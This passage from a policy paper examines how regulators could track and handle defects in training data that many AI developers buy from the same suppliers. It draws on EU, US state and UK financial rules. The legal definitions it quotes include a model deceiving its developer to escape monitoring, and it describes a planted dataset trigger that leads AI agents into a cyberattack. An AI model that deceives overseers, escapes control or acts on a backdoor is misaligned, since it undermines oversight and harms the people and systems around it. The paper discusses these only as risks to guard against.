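|---|---|---|
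| Public map | Deals mentioned in public documents | Private deals |
| Public incident register | Known breaches and failures | Sharing that has not yet caused visible harm |
| Published supplier lists | Each developer's suppliers | Which data each developer bought and used |
| Confidential dataset reports | Each dataset's customers, guide and AI model, and the models trained on it | Suppliers and developers outside the regulator's reach |

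### The EU's public summaries of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, including post-training. Developers can usually complete the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) without naming their data suppliers.

A developer that licensed data from the rightsholder only has to say so and state the type of data, such as text or images. It has to list other private datasets only if they are publicly known. For data that people labelled on commission, which is much of what Mercor and Surge sell, it writes a description in its own words. North and South could both write "tax questions by qualified accountants" without revealing that the same accountants wrote them.

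The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, and it designed the summary largely to help people enforce copyright and other rights. A rightsholder that licensed its work already knows who bought it. But this reasoning doesn't apply to shared defects, because a supplier's customers don't necessarily know about each other.

The template requires more detail about synthetic data. A developer has to name any AI model on the market that generated its training data, even if an outside company produced the data for it. The summaries should therefore show whether two developers' suppliers used the same model to write tasks, though not how much of the data came from that model.

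The EU has required developers to publish summaries of the training content for new general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025, and they have until August 2, 2027 to do so for older ones. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major developer. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic has since published a summary for Claude Opus 5, but the summary names no data supplier.

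The AI Office can also obtain information about training data confidentially. Annex XI of the AI Act requires many developers to document the type and provenance of their training data, and the Office can request this documentation. The annex doesn't specifically mention suppliers' names, but asking for them under it may be the quickest way for the EU to find out which developers share a supplier.

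### Incident reports in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. They must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these incidents the same way but sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

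An incident counts as critical in four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

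A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

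Most problems at a data supplier would not meet this definition:

| Event | Would a developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy a supplier's training data | No. The definition covers stolen model weights, not stolen data. |
| Faulty dosing records lead several hospitals' models to harm 60 patients | Probably not. An honest mistake is not one of the listed causes, and the harm might not count as a single incident. |
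| An intruder plants a trigger in a dataset, and AI agents trained on it carry out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably, if nobody was supervising the agents. |

Even a report of the cyberattack might not lead investigators to the supplier. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to name a dataset. Neither law requires the supplier to report anything.

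New York could close part of this gap without a new law. The RAISE Act lets a new state office consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also file a disclosure statement every two years with whatever information the office requires. The office could probably ask for a list of data suppliers, though a developer might object that accidental data errors have little to do with catastrophic risk. Registration is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

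Two developers affected by the same dataset might report to different states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could then spot a common cause more easily, provided the reports identified the dataset.

Standards bodies could also use these laws, which require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A standard for numbering datasets and recording their provenance could therefore spread without a separate law, although developers would not have to adopt it.

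### Could a financial regulator oversee a data supplier?

Britain lets its financial regulators oversee "critical third parties", companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. In July 2026, the Treasury designated the cloud providers Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, said "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" when thousands of firms use the same providers (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). On November 17, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

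Bloomberg is on the list, so a company that sells data can be designated. But oversight covers only specific systemic services to the financial sector, and a company qualifies only if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Mercor, which lists Citi as a customer, falls far short of that threshold. A supplier that sells only to AI developers is even less likely to qualify, because banks don't use its services directly. The developer would be a more natural candidate for designation.

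DORA offers a similar route in the EU, whose authorities published their first list of critical providers in November 2025. Bloomberg is on that list too. The law covers data services that a company provides digitally on a continuing basis, which would include a daily feed of credit records but might not include a one-off sale of training tasks. Regulators might also struggle to control foreign suppliers, and most of the large data suppliers are American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that regulators' power over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

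On September 18, 2026, the European Banking Authority issued guidelines for services outside DORA, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The guidelines might apply to a company that hires people to label a bank's loan applications, but they set out how the bank should manage the risk and don't put the supplier under supervision.

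These regimes are also better suited to interruptions than to errors. If Mercor closed for a month, models already trained on its data would work as before. Shelby proposes that financial firms set a limit on how inaccurate an AI system may become, as well as on how long it may be unavailable. For example, a bank could treat its loan service as having failed if more than 1% of the decisions in a weekly sample were wrong. This could catch a defect caused by purchased data even if nobody knew the cause.

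Because reporting is mandatory in finance, the first annual report under DORA could attribute a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Nobody can give a similar figure for AI models and their data suppliers.

### Audits and fallback plans for large suppliers

Regulators could give large data suppliers duties like those in IOSCO's principles for reference rates, such as keeping records, commissioning audits and planning for failure. To catch a shared misreading like the one in the refund data, an auditor would have to redo a sample of cases using the shop's own policy instead of checking how often workers agreed.

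Regulators could require developers to save a copy of each model before training it on a purchased dataset, and require hospitals and banks to keep a way of working without the model. This would be more useful than a fallback plan like those used for reference rates. A loan contract can switch to another rate, but switching datasets doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned.

Duties for large suppliers need a threshold, which is better based on the number of developers a supplier serves than on its revenue. If the duties applied to any supplier with three or more large developers as customers, some suppliers might turn away a third developer to avoid them. This would reduce how much developers share suppliers, but leave the developer turned away with fewer suppliers to choose from.

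### Training data and tests from the same company

A supplier that sells both training data and tests has a conflict of interest. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling certain other services to listed companies whose accounts they audit. A similar rule could stop a supplier from selling a developer both training data and a test in the same field.

That would remove the conflict of interest but not the risk of a shared error, because the supplier could still sell its data to North and its test to a shop choosing between North's model and South's. Having someone outside the supplier write the answer key would deal with both problems, and the supplier's experts could still write the questions. At the least, a developer that advertises a test score should have to say whether the test's maker also sold the developer training data. This disclosure would cost almost nothing.

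### Mergers and minority stakes

Competition authorities can prevent a market from becoming more concentrated, but their usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, can fail to reflect a loss of independent sources. If four equal-sized suppliers hold 75% of the market, a merger of two of them would raise the index by 0.07, to about 0.21. Under their 2023 guidelines, US authorities presume harm if a merger raises the index by more than 0.01, to above 0.18, so they would probably challenge this one.

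A merger between suppliers with 2% and 3% of the market would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by only 0.0012 on a scale of 0 to 1. But if they were the only two suppliers that employed pharmacists to write dosing tasks, developers could no longer use one supplier's tasks to check the other's. Authorities reviewing a merger should therefore also ask which developers would lose their only independent second source.

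They should look at minority stakes too. Meta bought only 49% of Scale AI, and this was enough to drive away rival developers.

### Notices of defective data

When a faulty part is in vehicles from several carmakers, US safety rules require both the part's manufacturer and each carmaker to report it. A similar rule for training data could require the supplier of a faulty dataset to notify the regulator and every customer that bought it. Each developer would then warn the companies that had built products on the affected models.

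A useful notice would identify the dataset, explain the mistake and include a few questions for testing whether a model has learned it. Developers could then check their models quickly, and many companies would be less likely to withdraw models on the same day for a defect that few of the models had.

Contracts can require suppliers to warn customers about defects in their data, but a small customer may not be able to negotiate that term, and a confidentiality clause may prevent the supplier from giving the warning. A legal duty to warn would solve both problems. Suppliers would still be tempted to keep quiet, as Moody's did about its coding error, so the law could punish concealment and protect suppliers that report promptly. If the defect is a planted trigger, the warning should stay confidential until developers have repaired their models, because anyone who knew the trigger could use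 it.

### Rehearsing a supplier's failure

Regulators could run simulated failures in which they tell several developers that a dataset they all license is defective. Each developer would have to find out which of its models had trained on the dataset, test them, list the customers to warn and estimate how long repairs would take. A developer that needed six weeks to trace the data would learn that its records were inadequate before a real defect occurred.

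Regulators could run exercises in which hospitals and banks work without the affected models for a day. If five of six hospitals named the same fallback model, the regulator would have found another shared dependency.

With the developers' consent, the regulator could also have a supplier plant wrong answers about an invented tax form in a data delivery. It could then count how many each developer caught and give all of them the full list of planted answers. Developers that knew about the exercise might check more carefully than usual, though.

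### Objections and replies

Disclosure could expose trade secrets, since a developer's purchases reveal its plans, and a list of the most widely used suppliers would help attackers choose which ones to target. Confidential reporting reduces both risks, and California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Because a regulator's database could also be hacked, it should hold dataset numbers and customers' names but not the data. Records of what each developer bought need much more protection than the names of the biggest suppliers, which are hardly secret.

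Compliance costs could also make the market more concentrated. A cost of $1 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a supplier with sales of $2 billion and 10% for a start-up with sales of $10 million. Some small suppliers might close or sell themselves to a large one. This is a good reason to exempt suppliers with few customers and to favor simple reports and notices over annual audits.

If a regulator certified some data suppliers, developers might check their data less and all buy from the same few, much as investors relied on credit ratings before 2008. Regulators can mostly avoid this by not issuing certificates and not treating developers more leniently for using a particular supplier. The British regime for critical third parties leaves financial firms responsible for managing their own suppliers and forbids a designated company from presenting its status as an endorsement. Some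 customers may still take supervision as a sign of quality.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has documented a case in which a data supplier's defect made many deployed models fail at once. Regulators have limited staff, and other AI risks are better documented. Nobody collects the records that would reveal such a case, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Still, expensive rules would be hard to justify without evidence that one has.

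### Measures worth their cost even if the risk is small

Defect notices and confidential dataset reports would be useful even if models never failed together. Suppose that 20 suppliers and 10 developers each spent $50,000 a year on them, or $1.5 million in total. If one developer found a mistake in the data and the notice saved the other nine about $170,000 each in finding it themselves, the savings would cover that year's cost.

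Two other measures need few enough resources to adopt now. Regulators and standard-setters could require developers to disclose when the maker of a test also sold them training data. They could also occasionally simulate a failure with a few volunteers, which would improve the volunteers' records and show how many planted errors they catch.

Compulsory audits, restrictions on suppliers selling both data and tests, and supervision like that of critical third parties would cost much more. Regulators should not impose these measures until they have evidence that several widely used models train on the same records and that developers' checks miss serious mistakes. Three years of dataset reports and a few exercises could provide that evidence. If they showed that rival developers rarely train on the same records, regulators could drop the reports and keep the defect notices.
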